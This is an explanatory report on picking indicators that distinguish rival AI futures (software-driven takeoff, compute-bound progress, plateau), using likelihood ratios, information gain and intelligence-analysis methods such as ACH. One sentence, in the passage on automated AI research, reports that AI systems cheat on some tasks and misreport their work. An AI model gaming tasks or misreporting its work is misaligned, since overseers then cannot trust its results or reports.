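# Choosing AI indicators that discriminate between rival scenarios

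## What makes an indicator discriminate

An indicator is something observable that people track over time because it may help show which of several possible futures is unfolding. Intelligence services have drawn up lists of indicators since the late 1940s to get early warning of war. People who follow artificial intelligence (AI) use indicators to judge how fast the technology will advance and what sets its pace. The many available indicators include test scores, spending on data centres, and the share of software that AI systems write. An indicator discriminates between two futures if we should expect to observe different things depending on which one is coming. Many popular indicators of AI progress do not meet this requirement.

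Three possible futures for AI are a software-driven takeoff, compute-bound progress and a plateau. In a takeoff, AI systems improve AI software at an accelerating pace without needing faster growth in computing hardware. Under compute-bound progress, AI keeps improving, but no faster than the supply of computing power allows. In a plateau, the best systems stay near one level for years. In all three futures, AI systems would write more than 80 per cent of the code at a leading AI company at the end of 2028. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) collects figures that already put Anthropic above 80 per cent by May 2026, and engineers would be unlikely to return to writing code by hand just because new models stopped improving. Although the 80 per cent figure is striking, it would therefore do little to help an observer tell which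 future is under way.

A measure of software efficiency can help discriminate between the scenarios. *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, an OECD working paper by Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026), reports that the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of AI performance halved roughly every eight months from 2012 to 2023. Suppose that during 2028 it halves every two months, while the amount of hardware AI companies own grows no faster than before. This could well happen early in a software-driven takeoff, but it should almost never happen under compute-bound progress and should not happen at all in a plateau.

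### Readings, signposts and scenarios

A *reading* is an indicator's value at a given date. For example, the share of code that AI writes is an indicator, and "over 80 per cent in May 2026" is a reading of it. A *signpost* is a reading, specified in advance, that is much more likely under one scenario than under its rivals. It has to be specified in advance because people who already know the result can make almost any outcome seem to fit their favourite theory.

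*Diagnosticity* is how much the probability of a reading differs between scenarios, measured by the ratio of those probabilities (the likelihood ratio). Suppose an analyst gives the 80 per cent reading a probability of 0.98 in a takeoff, 0.97 under compute-bound progress and 0.93 in a plateau. Seeing it should barely change her view. If she gives the two-month halving probabilities of 0.40, 0.02 and 0.005, seeing it should make her think a takeoff much more likely, even though she thought that a takeoff would more likely than not fail to show it by 2028. A good signpost can therefore be fairly improbable even under the scenario it points to.

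How well an indicator discriminates depends on its reading and on which two scenarios are being compared. For example, an AI system's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes skilled people. If time horizons keep doubling at their past pace through 2028, that would be strong evidence against the plateau scenario. The same reading would be much less useful for distinguishing compute-bound progress from a takeoff, since compute-bound progress predicts it and the early part of a takeoff might look the same.

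A *scenario* is a structured account of one plausible future. The UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) offers policymakers five, assigns them no probabilities, and warns that the real future will mix elements of several or move from one to another. Such scenarios are useful for testing whether a policy holds up in varied conditions, but they suit indicators badly, because if all of them can be partly true at once, no reading can count for one and against another. Pherson Associates' *Indicators* (2012), a set of training slides from a firm that teaches analytic methods, therefore tells analysts to begin with mutually exclusive scenarios. The three futures used here are mutually exclusive if they cover the same years, because each gives a different answer to what holds progress back in that period.

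### Compute, algorithms and automated research

*Compute* means chips, the data centres that house them, and the computing capacity they provide. AI developers use it to train models, which means adjusting a model's internal numbers on very large amounts of data until its outputs improve. They also use it to run finished models and to run experiments that help them find better ways of training. Hobbs and colleagues estimate that the compute used to train the most advanced models has grown more than fourfold a year since 2010.

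*Algorithmic progress* is improvement in methods and data that lowers the compute needed to reach a given capability. If the compute needed halves every eight months, a job that once took 1,000 chips takes 500 after eight months and 250 after sixteen, an efficiency gain of about 2.8 times a year. Halving every two months would be a gain of 64 times a year.

AI systems now do some of the research that produces algorithmic progress. They write code, run experiments and sometimes choose the next experiment. Chan and colleagues report, using Anthropic's own figures, that the share of the company's research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1 to 26 per cent between March and August 2026. The systems still cheat on some tasks, misreport their work and get stuck where experienced people would not. The three scenarios differ in what happens as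 that share rises.

### The three running scenarios

**Software-driven takeoff.** In this scenario, better AI systems add to the research workforce, which then builds still better systems, in a feedback loop. Chan and colleagues concentrate on software because an improved system can start doing research almost immediately, whereas better hardware takes years of manufacturing and construction. Several things could still break the loop. New ideas get harder to find as the easy ones run out, training data may run short, some tasks may resist automation, and a single large training run can take three months or more. Using historical estimates of how research effort turns into progress, Chan and colleagues calculate that the pace would rise tenfold within about a year and a half of AI taking over all the research, if no other bottleneck appears. A year of progress at today's rate would then take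 about five weeks. These estimates rest on limited data and a simple model, and they depend heavily on the assumption that no other bottleneck appears. The next few years would probably look ordinary at first. In the British government's version, AI systems outperform experts at virtually all cognitive tasks from 2029 onwards.

In **compute-bound progress**, the growing supply of chips both drives and limits AI progress. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) treats AI research as having two inputs, cognitive labour and compute for experiments. It derives two conditions for an explosion: labour must be able to replace compute fairly easily, and AI's self-improvement must outpace the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. Progress is compute-bound when labour cannot replace compute. A million artificial researchers sharing the same chips would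 then have plenty of ideas but wait a long time to test them. Whether AI research works this way is an open question. An explosion through software alone looks impossible if useful experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs, but researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small experiments. Chan and colleagues call the evidence mixed.

Progress that is limited by compute can still be fast. Hobbs and colleagues judge that training compute could keep growing at its recent rate until about 2030, reaching about 10,000 times what OpenAI used for GPT-4, before electricity supply starts to limit it. In their scenario of continued progress, AI systems in 2030 do many professional computer tasks that would take a person a month. Progress slows sooner if chips or power run short before then.

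In the **plateau** scenario, AI capability stops improving. Hobbs and colleagues describe existing approaches reaching fundamental limits, with no new invention on the scale of the transformer, the network design behind today's language models. The Centre for Future Generations' *Advanced AI possible futures* adds a "data wall", a shortage of training data. Businesses would keep building products with existing systems, so adoption and revenue could rise for years while capability stood still.

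Both accounts start the plateau too early. In the Centre's story, models still make mistakes in basic reasoning in 2026, and the OECD paper, which uses information up to October 2025, holds capabilities at roughly the level of that time. By February 2026 the time horizon on software tasks had reached about 12 hours at a 50 per cent success rate, up from about 4 minutes in March 2024, according to figures from the evaluation organisation METR cited by the Government Office for Science. A plateau beginning now would start from a much higher level, with AI already writing most of the code at leading companies. The OECD paper finds the evidence insufficient to dismiss a plateau, but the British report has no such scenario. Even its lowest setting for capability in 2030 gives systems substantially better than those of 2026.

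### Confirming signs and distinguishing signs

A *confirming sign* is a reading to expect if my scenario is true. A *distinguishing sign* is one to expect if my scenario is true and not to expect if yours is. The rise in Anthropic's figure from 1 to 26 per cent in five months is a confirming sign of a takeoff, since a takeoff requires AI to take over research and the figure shows this happening. But it doesn't distinguish a takeoff from compute-bound progress, because people who expect compute-bound progress also think that companies will automate research as fast as they can, and that the automated researchers will then wait for chips. To tell the two scenarios apart, we can check whether software improves faster as the automated share rises.

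In "Slow Burn", one of the British scenarios, progress slows after 2028 under limits on compute, data and current model designs. Even so, AI systems write nearly all code and speed up AI research without fully automating it. Anyone who treated "AI writes nearly all code" as a sign of takeoff could therefore mistake this slowdown for one.

It is just as easy to misread evidence as favoring slower progress. Chip shortages are expected if compute limits progress, but they are also expected in a takeoff, because a company whose automated researchers were improving every month would want all the chips it could buy. A disappointing model release is consistent with a plateau, but also with continued progress in which some releases disappoint.

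An indicator may discriminate between one pair of scenarios but fit both scenarios in another pair. The RAND report *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) proposes that planners set observable triggers for rethinking their assumptions. One trigger is AI substantially automating more than half of AI research. It is meant to make people who expect very capable AI to be far off reconsider, and it seems well chosen for that purpose. It would be much less useful for deciding between takeoff and compute-bound progress. The share of research that AI has automated is also hard to measure. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) cautions that the available data, mostly test scores, may not reflect how far automation has gone in practice. It proposes tracking measures such as how researchers spend their time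 and how much research spending goes to capital.

### From warning lists to diagnostic indicators

The habit of listing signs in advance comes largely from Cold War intelligence. The National Indications Center, a small US office with the job of warning of a surprise attack, kept a list of 123 types of action that a country of the Soviet or Chinese bloc might take if it intended to wage war. The items ranged from moving long-range bombers to forward bases to cancelling visits abroad by Soviet scientists. Patton, in *The Monitoring of War Indicators*, an insider's account of the system, separates an *indicator*, an action that the Soviets must take before they are ready for hostilities, from an *indication*, the evidence that they are taking it. (An indication is close to what this report calls a reading.)

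Patton saw clearly that indicators need to discriminate. Among the questions he wanted a list to answer were which steps would "only, or most likely" follow a decision to go to war, and how to tell precautions from preparations during a crisis. Yet he also recommended that analysts assume the Soviets were looking for an opportune time to attack, and consider every military exercise as a deployment or a possible rehearsal. This bias is defensible for an office that must not miss an attack, but it produces a list based on a single hypothesis. Analysts write down what the enemy would do before a war and watch for it, without asking how often the same things happen when no war is coming. Armies hold exercises in peacetime, and a frightened government may alert its air defences because it expects to be attacked. Observing twenty such items can feel like mounting proof, even when each is nearly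 as likely in a tense but peaceful month as before a war.

In the early 1960s, Ramsey and Boerner tried to find out in *A Study in Indications Methodology* which indicators could distinguish one kind of hostile action from another. They chose seven hypotheses, including premeditated surprise attack, pre-emptive attack, limited war, guerrilla warfare and a diplomatic crisis with no military intent. Five experienced judges each made 196 judgments, scoring a sample of 28 indicators against every hypothesis from +2 for strong support to −2 for strong evidence against. In a toy example, they explained that an indicator that scores 1.5 on two hypotheses supports both but gives no basis for choosing between them.

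The full analysis cut the sample to eight indicators. Limited war and guerrilla warfare had very similar score profiles, so those eight indicators would have done little to separate them, while surprise attack, pre-emption and escalation each had a distinct profile. The scores were only expert opinion, and the study did not consider how likely each action was to occur or to be detected. Even so, scoring protected against a kind of mistake that the study itself went on to make. It explained the position of the limited-war hypotheses on its chart partly by a stand-down of the Soviet tactical air force for maintenance, on the grounds that a limited war would use tactical aircraft. A letter to the journal, also headed *Study in Indications Methodology*, pointed out that the judges had scored a stand-down as evidence *against* all three of those hypotheses.

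Later teaching turned the lesson into a checklist. Pherson Associates name five qualities of a good indicator:

- **Observable:** analysts can actually collect it.
- **Valid:** it measures what they take it to measure.
- **Reliable:** different people looking at the same evidence record the same reading.
- **Stable:** it keeps its meaning over time, so that readings from different years can be compared.
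- **Unique:** it points to one future and not to several.

An indicator can have the first four qualities and still be useless for choosing between scenarios. The share of code that AI writes may well be an example. Uniqueness is the quality that matters for discrimination, and the slides advise analysts to discard signs that point to multiple futures. They also allow for signs that are unique only in combination. Their list for spotting an illegal drug laboratory includes covered windows, exhaust fans that run in cold weather and unusually high electricity bills. Each sign has innocent explanations, but it would be unusual for a house without a laboratory to show all of them.

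Most signs of AI progress could appear under more than one scenario. Even the two-month halving could come from one human researcher's brilliant idea, with no feedback loop. An analyst who threw out every reading with a second possible explanation would have almost nothing left to watch, so the practical task is to estimate how much more probable a reading is under one scenario than under another.

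## Likelihood ratios as the measure of an indicator's value

In the mid-1970s a group of CIA analysts listed four things that might happen in the Middle East within 30 days, one of them an Israeli attack on Arab states, and judged how probable each new piece of news would be under each of the four. Schweitzer's *Bayesian Analysis for Intelligence* works through a simplified version with two hypotheses and one piece of news, a remark by Israel's finance minister that the country's economic situation was one of war and scarcity. An analyst gives that remark a probability of 0.99 if Israel is planning a major offensive against Syria and 0.80 if it is not. Although the remark fits the attack hypothesis almost perfectly, it should raise her probability of an attack only from 10 to 12 per cent, because she would also expect to hear it if no attack were planned.

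### Bayes' rule in odds form

The arithmetic behind that small step is Bayes' rule, which is easiest to use with odds. The odds of scenario X against scenario Y are the probability of X divided by the probability of Y, so a 10 per cent chance of an attack means odds of 1 to 9. When a reading comes in,

odds after = odds before × (probability of the reading under X ÷ probability of the reading under Y)

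The fraction in brackets is the likelihood ratio. For the minister's remark it is 0.99 ÷ 0.80, or about 1.24. Multiplying 1/9 by 1.24 gives odds of about 0.14, a probability of 12 per cent. Even dramatic news leaves the odds unchanged if its ratio is exactly 1.

The rule separates what a reading means from how probable the scenarios were beforehand. *Bayes' Theorem for Intelligence Analysis*, by Zlotnick, describes earlier CIA trials in which analysts supplied only the likelihood ratios and a computer kept the running odds. Zlotnick thought this would make people more honest, since an analyst who assumes each hypothesis true in turn has no earlier opinion to defend. But a large ratio does not by itself make a scenario probable, as Crupi et al. (2009) point out. If takeoff and compute-bound progress are the only scenarios considered and takeoff starts at 2 per cent, a reading that is five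 times as probable under takeoff raises it to only 9 per cent.

Multiplying the ratios for many readings is awkward, so it often helps to add their logarithms instead. The logarithm of a likelihood ratio is called the *weight of evidence*. According to the statistician Good, in *Weight of Evidence*, Alan Turing used the likelihood ratio in codebreaking in 1941 and named a unit for its logarithm, the *deciban*. A weight in decibans is ten times the base-10 logarithm of the ratio. A ratio of 2 gives about 3 decibans, a ratio of 10 gives 10 and a ratio of 100 gives 20, while evidence against a scenario has a negative weight. Good judged one deciban to be about the smallest weight that people can perceive, which is slightly more than the weight of the minister's remark.

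### Two indicators and three scenarios

Suppose an analyst gives a probability of 0.3 to a software-driven takeoff, 0.5 to compute-bound progress and 0.2 to a plateau. These starting probabilities are her *priors*. All probabilities here and in the examples below are invented.

Indicator A is whether a headline benchmark saturates within a year. A benchmark is a standard test for AI systems, and it saturates when the best systems score so close to the maximum that the test can no longer distinguish between them. The analyst gives saturation a probability of 0.95 in a takeoff, 0.90 under compute-bound progress and 0.80 in a plateau. The plateau figure is high because companies could still tune existing systems to a famous test.

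Indicator B is whether algorithmic progress accelerates during the year while the compute used for research stays flat. She gives this a probability of 0.5 in a takeoff, 0.1 under compute-bound progress and 0.02 in a plateau.

To update on B, she multiplies each prior by the probability of B under that scenario, which gives 0.15, 0.05 and 0.004. These add up to 0.204, her overall probability of seeing B. She then divides each product by 0.204 to get the new probabilities.

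| | Takeoff | Compute-bound | Plateau |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| Probability of seeing A | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| After seeing A | 0.32 | 0.50 | 0.18 |
| After not seeing A | 0.14 | 0.48 | 0.38 |
| Probability of seeing B | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| After seeing B | 0.74 | 0.25 | 0.02 |
| After not seeing B | 0.19 | 0.57 | 0.25 |

(Rounding makes some rows add up to slightly more than 1.)

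Seeing the benchmark saturate barely moves her. Seeing algorithms speed up on flat compute makes takeoff the clear favourite.

With three scenarios, each reading has a likelihood ratio for each pair. Seeing B favours takeoff over compute-bound progress by 5 to 1, takeoff over a plateau by 25 to 1, and compute-bound progress over a plateau by 5 to 1. The ratios for A are 1.06, 1.19 and 1.13, all less than one deciban of evidence. Because the weight of evidence depends on which pair is compared, Good's notation for it includes both hypotheses.

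Comparing takeoff with "anything else" would give a single ratio again, but that ratio would depend on the analyst's priors for the other scenarios. The probability of B under "anything else" is an average over compute-bound progress and a plateau, weighted by how likely she thinks each of them is. With her priors, the ratio is about 6.5. If she swapped the priors for those two scenarios, it would be about 12, although she had learned nothing new about B. A ratio between two specific scenarios doesn't depend on these priors.

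### Expected information gain

An analyst choosing what to watch doesn't know the reading yet, so she needs an average over the possible readings. Lindley proposed one in 1956, based on Claude Shannon's mathematical theory of communication. Shannon measured uncertainty by *entropy*, which is calculated by multiplying each probability by the base-2 logarithm of its reciprocal and adding up the results. Entropy is measured in bits, and a fair coin toss has one bit. Lindley's measure, *expected information gain*, is the entropy before the reading minus the average entropy after it, with each possible reading weighted by its probability.

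The analyst's priors have an entropy of 1.49 bits. She has a 20.4 per cent chance of seeing B, which would cut the entropy to 0.93 bits, and a 79.6 per cent chance of not seeing it, which would cut it to 1.42. The weighted average is 1.32 bits, so checking for B reduces the entropy by about 0.17 bits on average. The same calculation for A gives about 0.02 bits. By this measure B is worth more than eight times as much as A.

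She would learn a good deal if A did not happen. Continued failure on a famous benchmark is four times as probable in a plateau as in a takeoff (0.20 against 0.05), and it would raise her probability of a plateau from 0.20 to 0.38. But she expects that outcome only about one time in ten. Otherwise she learns almost nothing, so A is a poor choice if she can follow only a few indicators. She should still take notice if she hears that the benchmark has *not* saturated.

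### Readings on a scale

Most indicators of AI progress are numerical rather than yes-or-no. For a numerical indicator, the likelihood ratio is the height of one scenario's probability density curve at the observed value divided by the height of the other's.

One possible indicator is the number of times software efficiency doubles in a year. Historically, the compute needed for the same performance has halved every eight months, which is 1.5 doublings a year. Suppose compute-bound progress predicts a bell curve centred on 1.5 and takeoff predicts one centred on 3.5, both with a standard deviation of 1. A reading of 2.5 then has a likelihood ratio of 1 and favours neither scenario. A reading of 3.5 favours takeoff by 7 to 1, and a reading of 4.5 by 55 to 1. If the takeoff curve were twice as wide, a reading of 3.5 would favour takeoff by less than 4 to 1, so a vague scenario gains less support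 than a precise one even when its central prediction is correct.

Analysts often turn such a number into a signpost by fixing a cut-off, such as "more than 2.5 doublings". In this example, 84 per cent of takeoffs would pass it, and so would 16 per cent of compute-bound futures, for a likelihood ratio of about 5. The cut-off gives that same ratio to a reading of 2.6, whose exact ratio is 1.2, and to a reading of 4.5, whose exact ratio is 55. Ginebra (2007), in *On the Measure of the Information in a Statistical Experiment*, sets out the general principle, which goes back to the statistician David Blackwell. If an observer can produce reading Y from reading X, with or without adding random noise, then Y is never more useful than X for any decision. Fixing a cut-off in advance still helps guard against hindsight, but the analyst should record the number itself and update on that.

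An indicator with a high average weight of evidence can still give weak or misleading evidence in the year that matters, because single readings vary widely around the average. In the bell-curve example, the reading favours the true scenario by almost 9 decibans on average, but one time in six it favours the false one. Good gives an example with a stronger indicator, using a result of Turing's about normally distributed weights. An indicator that yields 16 decibans on average, a ratio of 40, will yield less than 4 decibans, a ratio of 2.5, about one time in six.

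### Evidence from absence

Not seeing B lowers the probability of takeoff from 0.30 to 0.19. It must fall because seeing B would raise it, and the average of the analyst's possible later probabilities, weighted by how likely each is, must equal her present one (0.204 × 0.74 + 0.796 × 0.19 ≈ 0.30). Someone who says that an acceleration would greatly strengthen the case for takeoff, but that a year without one would be no evidence against it, is contradicting herself unless she already thought an acceleration very unlikely.

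Good reports another check on such judgments, also from Turing. The average likelihood ratio in favour of a false hypothesis is exactly 1. If progress is in fact compute-bound, B happens 10 per cent of the time and multiplies the odds of takeoff by 5. The other 90 per cent of the time B doesn't happen, and its absence multiplies the odds by 0.56. Weighted by probability, each outcome contributes 0.5, so the average is 1. An analyst whose numbers fail this test has made a mistake.

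A lack of reports is evidence only to the extent that observers would have heard about an event. Suppose outsiders have a 40 per cent chance of learning about an acceleration inside the AI companies, and that they never raise a false alarm. A report of an acceleration would still favour takeoff over compute-bound progress by 5 to 1, but a year without a report would multiply the odds of takeoff by only 0.83, instead of 0.56. Schweitzer noticed that his colleagues' evidence was biased because news reports cover events and rarely mention that nothing has changed. When it seemed necessary, the group therefore added an item to assess how likely it was, under each hypothesis, that *only* the listed events would occur and come to light.

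Deadlines matter for the same reason. The absence of B is weaker evidence at midyear than in December. Readings can also go out of date when the question is about current policy. Zlotnick's example is the Soviet assurance in the summer of 1962 that military aid to Cuba was purely defensive. An analyst had no reason to treat this as a permanent promise, even if they believed it.

### Measurement error

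Researchers can't observe algorithmic progress directly, so they estimate it from test results and from guesses about how much compute each model used. The analyst therefore sees only an estimate of B. Suppose the estimate shows an acceleration 80 per cent of the time when there is one, and 10 per cent of the time when there isn't. In a takeoff, the probability that it shows an acceleration is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.1, or 0.45. Under compute-bound progress it is 0.17, and in a plateau it is 0.114.

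The likelihood ratio of takeoff to compute-bound progress falls from 5 to 2.6, and the ratio of takeoff to a plateau falls from 25 to 4. False alarms cause most of the drop. In a plateau, almost every reported acceleration would be a false alarm, and no reading from this instrument can have a ratio above 8, its detection rate of 0.8 divided by its false-alarm rate of 0.1. Expected information gain drops from 0.17 to 0.07 bits. B is still a much better indicator than A, but an analyst who ignored the error would raise the probability of takeoff to 0.74 when the report justified only 0.56.

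The error rates should come from the instrument's record, not from how plausible its latest result seems. In Zlotnick's example, an analyst in 1962 might have dismissed Cuban refugees' reports of missiles because he thought the Soviet Union would never do anything so foolish. His doubts about the hypothesis would then have led him to reject evidence that could have corrected them.

### Dependent readings

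An analyst can add the weights of evidence from different readings only if the readings are independent *given the scenario*, meaning that once she assumes a scenario, learning one reading doesn't change the probability she gives to the next. If that probability does change, she has to calculate the second likelihood ratio from probabilities that take the first reading into account.

Suppose the analyst sees B and raises her probability of takeoff to 0.74. A second research group, working from mostly the same public data, then announces that it too has found an acceleration. Given the first group's finding, the second had a 95 per cent chance of finding an acceleration in a takeoff and a 90 per cent chance under either of the other scenarios. The second announcement therefore has a likelihood ratio of only 1.06, which raises the probability of takeoff to 0.75. If she treated it as independent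 confirmation and multiplied by 5 and 25 again, she would wrongly arrive at 0.94.

Readings can be dependent without influencing each other. The draft textbook chapter *Elementary Hypothesis Testing* (1995) gives the example of apple and peach crops. Neither affects the other, but news of a poor apple harvest should still change what we expect of the peaches. Similarly, one good new model raises many benchmark scores at once, so ten record scores in a month may provide little more evidence than one.

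*On the Sample Information About Parameter and Prediction* (Ebrahimi, Soofi and Soyer, 2010) shows that a statistician learns less about an underlying average from the same number of observations when they are more correlated, and needs a larger sample to make up the loss. In the simplest case, ten scores with a correlation of 0.5 between each pair are as informative about the average as 1.8 independent scores, and adding more scores of the same kind could never raise that equivalent above 2.

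Dependence can also make readings stronger evidence together than their separate likelihood ratios imply. Indicator B, for example, combines accelerating algorithmic progress with flat research compute. Algorithmic progress might accelerate under compute-bound progress if companies had much more compute for experiments, and research compute might stay flat in a plateau because investors had lost interest, but the two together are hard to explain without a takeoff.

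### Ratios that are themselves uncertain

All these calculations need probabilities that nobody knows precisely and that analysts usually have to get from forecasters. A simple precaution is to change the probabilities slightly and check whether the conclusion still holds. If each probability for A could be off by 0.05, its likelihood ratio for takeoff over compute-bound progress could be anywhere from 0.95 to 1.18, so the analyst can't be sure which scenario a saturated benchmark favours. The same errors put B's ratio between 3 and 11, so B still favours takeoff, though it's uncertain how strongly.

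Very small probabilities need more care. If B's probability in a plateau were 0.005 instead of 0.02, the ratio of takeoff to a plateau would be 100 instead of 25, and few people can tell those two probabilities apart by intuition. Schweitzer warns that a probability of zero eliminates a hypothesis regardless of later evidence, and advises replacing it with a very small number.

When the uncertainty comes from different versions of a scenario, the analyst should average the probabilities and then take the ratio. Suppose compute-bound progress has two equally likely versions. B has a probability of 0.18 in the version where researchers can still make quick discoveries with small experiments, and 0.02 in the version where they can't. The average is 0.10, which gives the original ratio of 5. Averaging the two ratios, 2.8 and 25, would give almost 14 and badly overstate the evidence.

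This kind of uncertainty also makes successive readings dependent. After one acceleration, the version with small experiments is nine times as likely as the other, so the probability of a second acceleration under compute-bound progress rises from 0.10 to about 0.16. If the probability of a second acceleration in a takeoff is still 0.5, the likelihood ratio falls from 5 to about 3.

Zlotnick saw the same thing happen in warnings of war. A large country might threaten a small neighbour for months and then move troops to the border. The hypothesis "no invasion" covers both calm and heavy pressure that stops short of war. By the time the troops move, the threats have ruled out calm, and troop movements are almost as likely under heavy pressure as before an invasion, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1. An analyst who read the movements correctly at the time would hardly have changed her mind,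 even though they look like an obvious warning in hindsight.

### Other measures of usefulness

Expected information gain is one of several ways to score a question before knowing the answer. Nelson (2005), in *Finding useful questions*, compares it with three others that psychologists have used:

- **Average likelihood ratio**, which Nelson calls Bayesian diagnosticity: take the ratio for each possible answer, always with the larger probability on top, and average over the answers.
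- **Probability gain:** how much the answer is expected to improve the chance of picking the true hypothesis.
- **Impact:** how far the answer is expected to move the probabilities, up or down, averaged over the hypotheses.

These measures often agree, but they can differ when a reading is rare and nearly conclusive. Suppose an analyst also watches for a leaked document showing that a company's AI systems designed their own successor without help. She gives such a leak a probability of 0.02 in a takeoff and 0.00001 in each of the other two scenarios, a likelihood ratio of 2,000.

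| | Indicator A | Indicator B | Leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average likelihood ratio (takeoff and compute-bound only) | 1.1 | 2.6 | 16 |
| Expected information gain, in bits | 0.02 | 0.17 | 0.01 |
| Probability gain | 0 | 0.10 | 0.006 |
| Impact | 0.03 | 0.12 | 0.006 |

The leak scores far higher on average likelihood ratio, although the analyst would almost certainly wait all year without seeing one. Nelson found the same fault in this measure after recording the sex and appearance of about 500 people walking across a university campus. No man there wore a skirt and no woman had a beard, so by average likelihood ratio, questions about skirts and beards were infinitely useful. But few people had either feature, and an observer who asked about a skirt would have guessed a passer-by's sex correctly only 52 per cent of the time, compared with 93 per cent for one who asked about hair length.

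Averaging the logarithms of the ratios helps in the leak example, where it puts the leak last, but any answer that completely rules out a hypothesis still counts as infinitely useful. Nelson also asked 151 students to rank four questions. About a third ranked them exactly as information gain would, and nobody's ranking matched the average likelihood ratio or its logarithmic version.

Nelson concludes that the average likelihood ratio is not a useful measure of a question's value. The criticism is persuasive for choosing which indicators to watch, but it doesn't affect how to use the likelihood ratio of a reading that has already arrived. If the leak did appear, an analyst would be right to multiply the prior odds by 2,000.

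Whether A or the leak is the better indicator depends on whether they are scored by probability gain or information gain. A has a probability gain of zero, because compute-bound progress remains the most likely scenario whether or not the benchmark saturates. Probability gain suits someone who must bet once on a single scenario and loses the same amount for any wrong guess. It undervalues A for someone who will follow events for years, because several small shifts can eventually change which scenario leads. Impact and information gain usually give more similar results, though information gain gives more weight to readings that push a scenario's probability towards one or zero.

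Lindley intended his measure for people who want knowledge and have no immediate decision to make, and it seems the best default for long-term monitoring. If one mistake would do far more harm than another, the analyst should work out how each reading of an indicator would change her decisions. Ginebra argues that no single number can capture everything that makes an observation informative.

An indicator can have a high expected information gain overall and still not distinguish between two of the scenarios. For example, time horizons that keep doubling at their past pace might have a probability of 0.9 in a takeoff, 0.9 under compute-bound progress and 0.1 in a plateau. The expected information gain of this indicator is 0.36 bits, twice that of B, but all of it comes from separating the plateau from the other two scenarios. An analyst who mainly wants to know whether compute will hold back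 a takeoff should calculate the gain for takeoff and compute-bound progress alone, which is 0.14 bits for B and zero for the time-horizon indicator.

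## Scoring evidence against every scenario in a matrix

Suppose an analyst suspects a software-driven takeoff and knows that takeoffs would produce a certain reading 90 per cent of the time. She should next ask how often compute-bound progress would produce it, but many people would instead ask how often takeoffs produce some other reading. Psychologists call this mistake *pseudodiagnosticity*, which means treating data about a favoured hypothesis as diagnostic without checking how well they fit its rivals. Doherty, Mynatt, Tweney and Schiavo devised a test for it in 1979, in which people choose which data about two hypotheses to see. *Confirmation Bias in Complex Analyses* (Cheikes, Brown et al., 2004) reports that people typically ask for data about the hypothesis they already have in mind.

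A related habit is *positive testing*, or checking only cases where the hypothesis predicts a yes. In a puzzle Wason introduced in 1960, people are told that the numbers 2-4-6 follow a rule and try other sequences to work out what it is. Someone who suspects "numbers that go up by two" tries 1-3-5, hears that it fits, and may never discover that the rule is any three ascending numbers. Klayman and Ha pointed out in 1987 that positive testing is sometimes the only way to prove a guess wrong. If the guess were "any ascending numbers" and the true rule were "up by two", trying 1-2-3 would get a no and expose the error, but a descending sequence would get the no that the guess predicts. An analyst can therefore reasonably look for what a takeoff predicts, as long as they also ask what the other scenarios predict.

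Professionals have the same trouble. In a 1989 experiment described by Cheikes and colleagues, Tolcott, Marvin and Lehner asked pairs of army intelligence analysts to judge which of three routes an enemy would take. The analysts received three batches of reports, each with three items supporting each of the two most likely routes and nine neutral items. Although the evidence was balanced, the analysts tended to grow more confident in whichever route they had favoured at the start. They usually recognised contrary reports but gave them less weight than supporting ones, and sometimes dismissed them as deception.

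### Heuer's eight steps

Richards Heuer, a CIA analyst, designed the *analysis of competing hypotheses* (ACH) to break this habit. *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses*, a chapter of Heuer's *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999), sets out eight steps:

1. List the hypotheses, preferably with a group of people who see the problem differently.
2. List the evidence and arguments for and against each one, including assumptions and things that should have happened but haven't.
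3. Draw a matrix with the hypotheses across the top and the evidence down the side. Take one item at a time and mark, across its row, whether it is consistent with each hypothesis.
4. Reword the hypotheses if necessary, and delete rows that don't help to tell them apart.
5. Work down the columns and judge each hypothesis, mainly by the evidence against it.
6. Check how the conclusion would change if a few critical items were wrong or misleading.
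7. Report how likely all the hypotheses are, not only the leading one.
8. Name future milestones that would show events taking a different course.

Ramsey and Boerner's judges had filled in a similar grid in the early 1960s. Heuer made it a routine that a single analyst could use to answer a question. The most important part is working across the rows, because the analyst then has to judge each item of evidence against every hypothesis before moving to the next. In the chapter's analogy, evidence that fits every hypothesis is like a high temperature, from which a doctor can tell that a patient is ill but not which illness the patient has.

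Its worked example uses invented evidence to ask whether Iraq would retaliate for the 1993 US bombing of its intelligence headquarters. A public statement by Saddam Hussein gets the same mark in every column, since he might promise restraint and then attack, or threaten and do nothing. More frequent radio broadcasts to Iraqi agents are diagnostic, because they would be more likely before a retaliation. But the item that decides the answer is an assumption, and step 6 is meant to catch such cases.

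In step 5, which is more controversial, Heuer tells analysts to look at the minuses, since anyone can compile a long list of evidence consistent with almost any reasonable hypothesis. The hypothesis with the fewest minuses is probably the most likely. Heuer calls this "only a rough ranking" and adds that the matrix should not dictate the conclusion.

A lack of support doesn't count as a minus either. In 1998 American intelligence reported no sign that India would soon test nuclear weapons, shortly before India tested them. According to the chapter, analysts should have asked whether they could expect to see any sign if India were hiding its preparations.

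### Rating indicators before anything happens

Analysts mostly use Heuer's matrix to sort evidence they already have. The Indicators Validator, a technique taught by Pherson Associates, applies the same grid to possible future events. Analysts put mutually exclusive scenarios across the top and candidate indicators down the side. They rate how likely each indicator is to appear in each scenario, on a five-point scale from "highly likely" to "highly unlikely". They move the most diagnostic rows to the top, remove indicators with few "unlikely" or "highly unlikely" ratings, and check that every scenario still has enough indicators.

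This wording improves on ACH's. "Is the evidence consistent with the hypothesis?" could mean how probable the evidence is if the hypothesis is true, how probable the hypothesis is given the evidence, or just whether the two seem to go together. With the Validator, analysts judge the probability of the indicator given the scenario, which is the quantity used in a likelihood ratio, although they answer in words.

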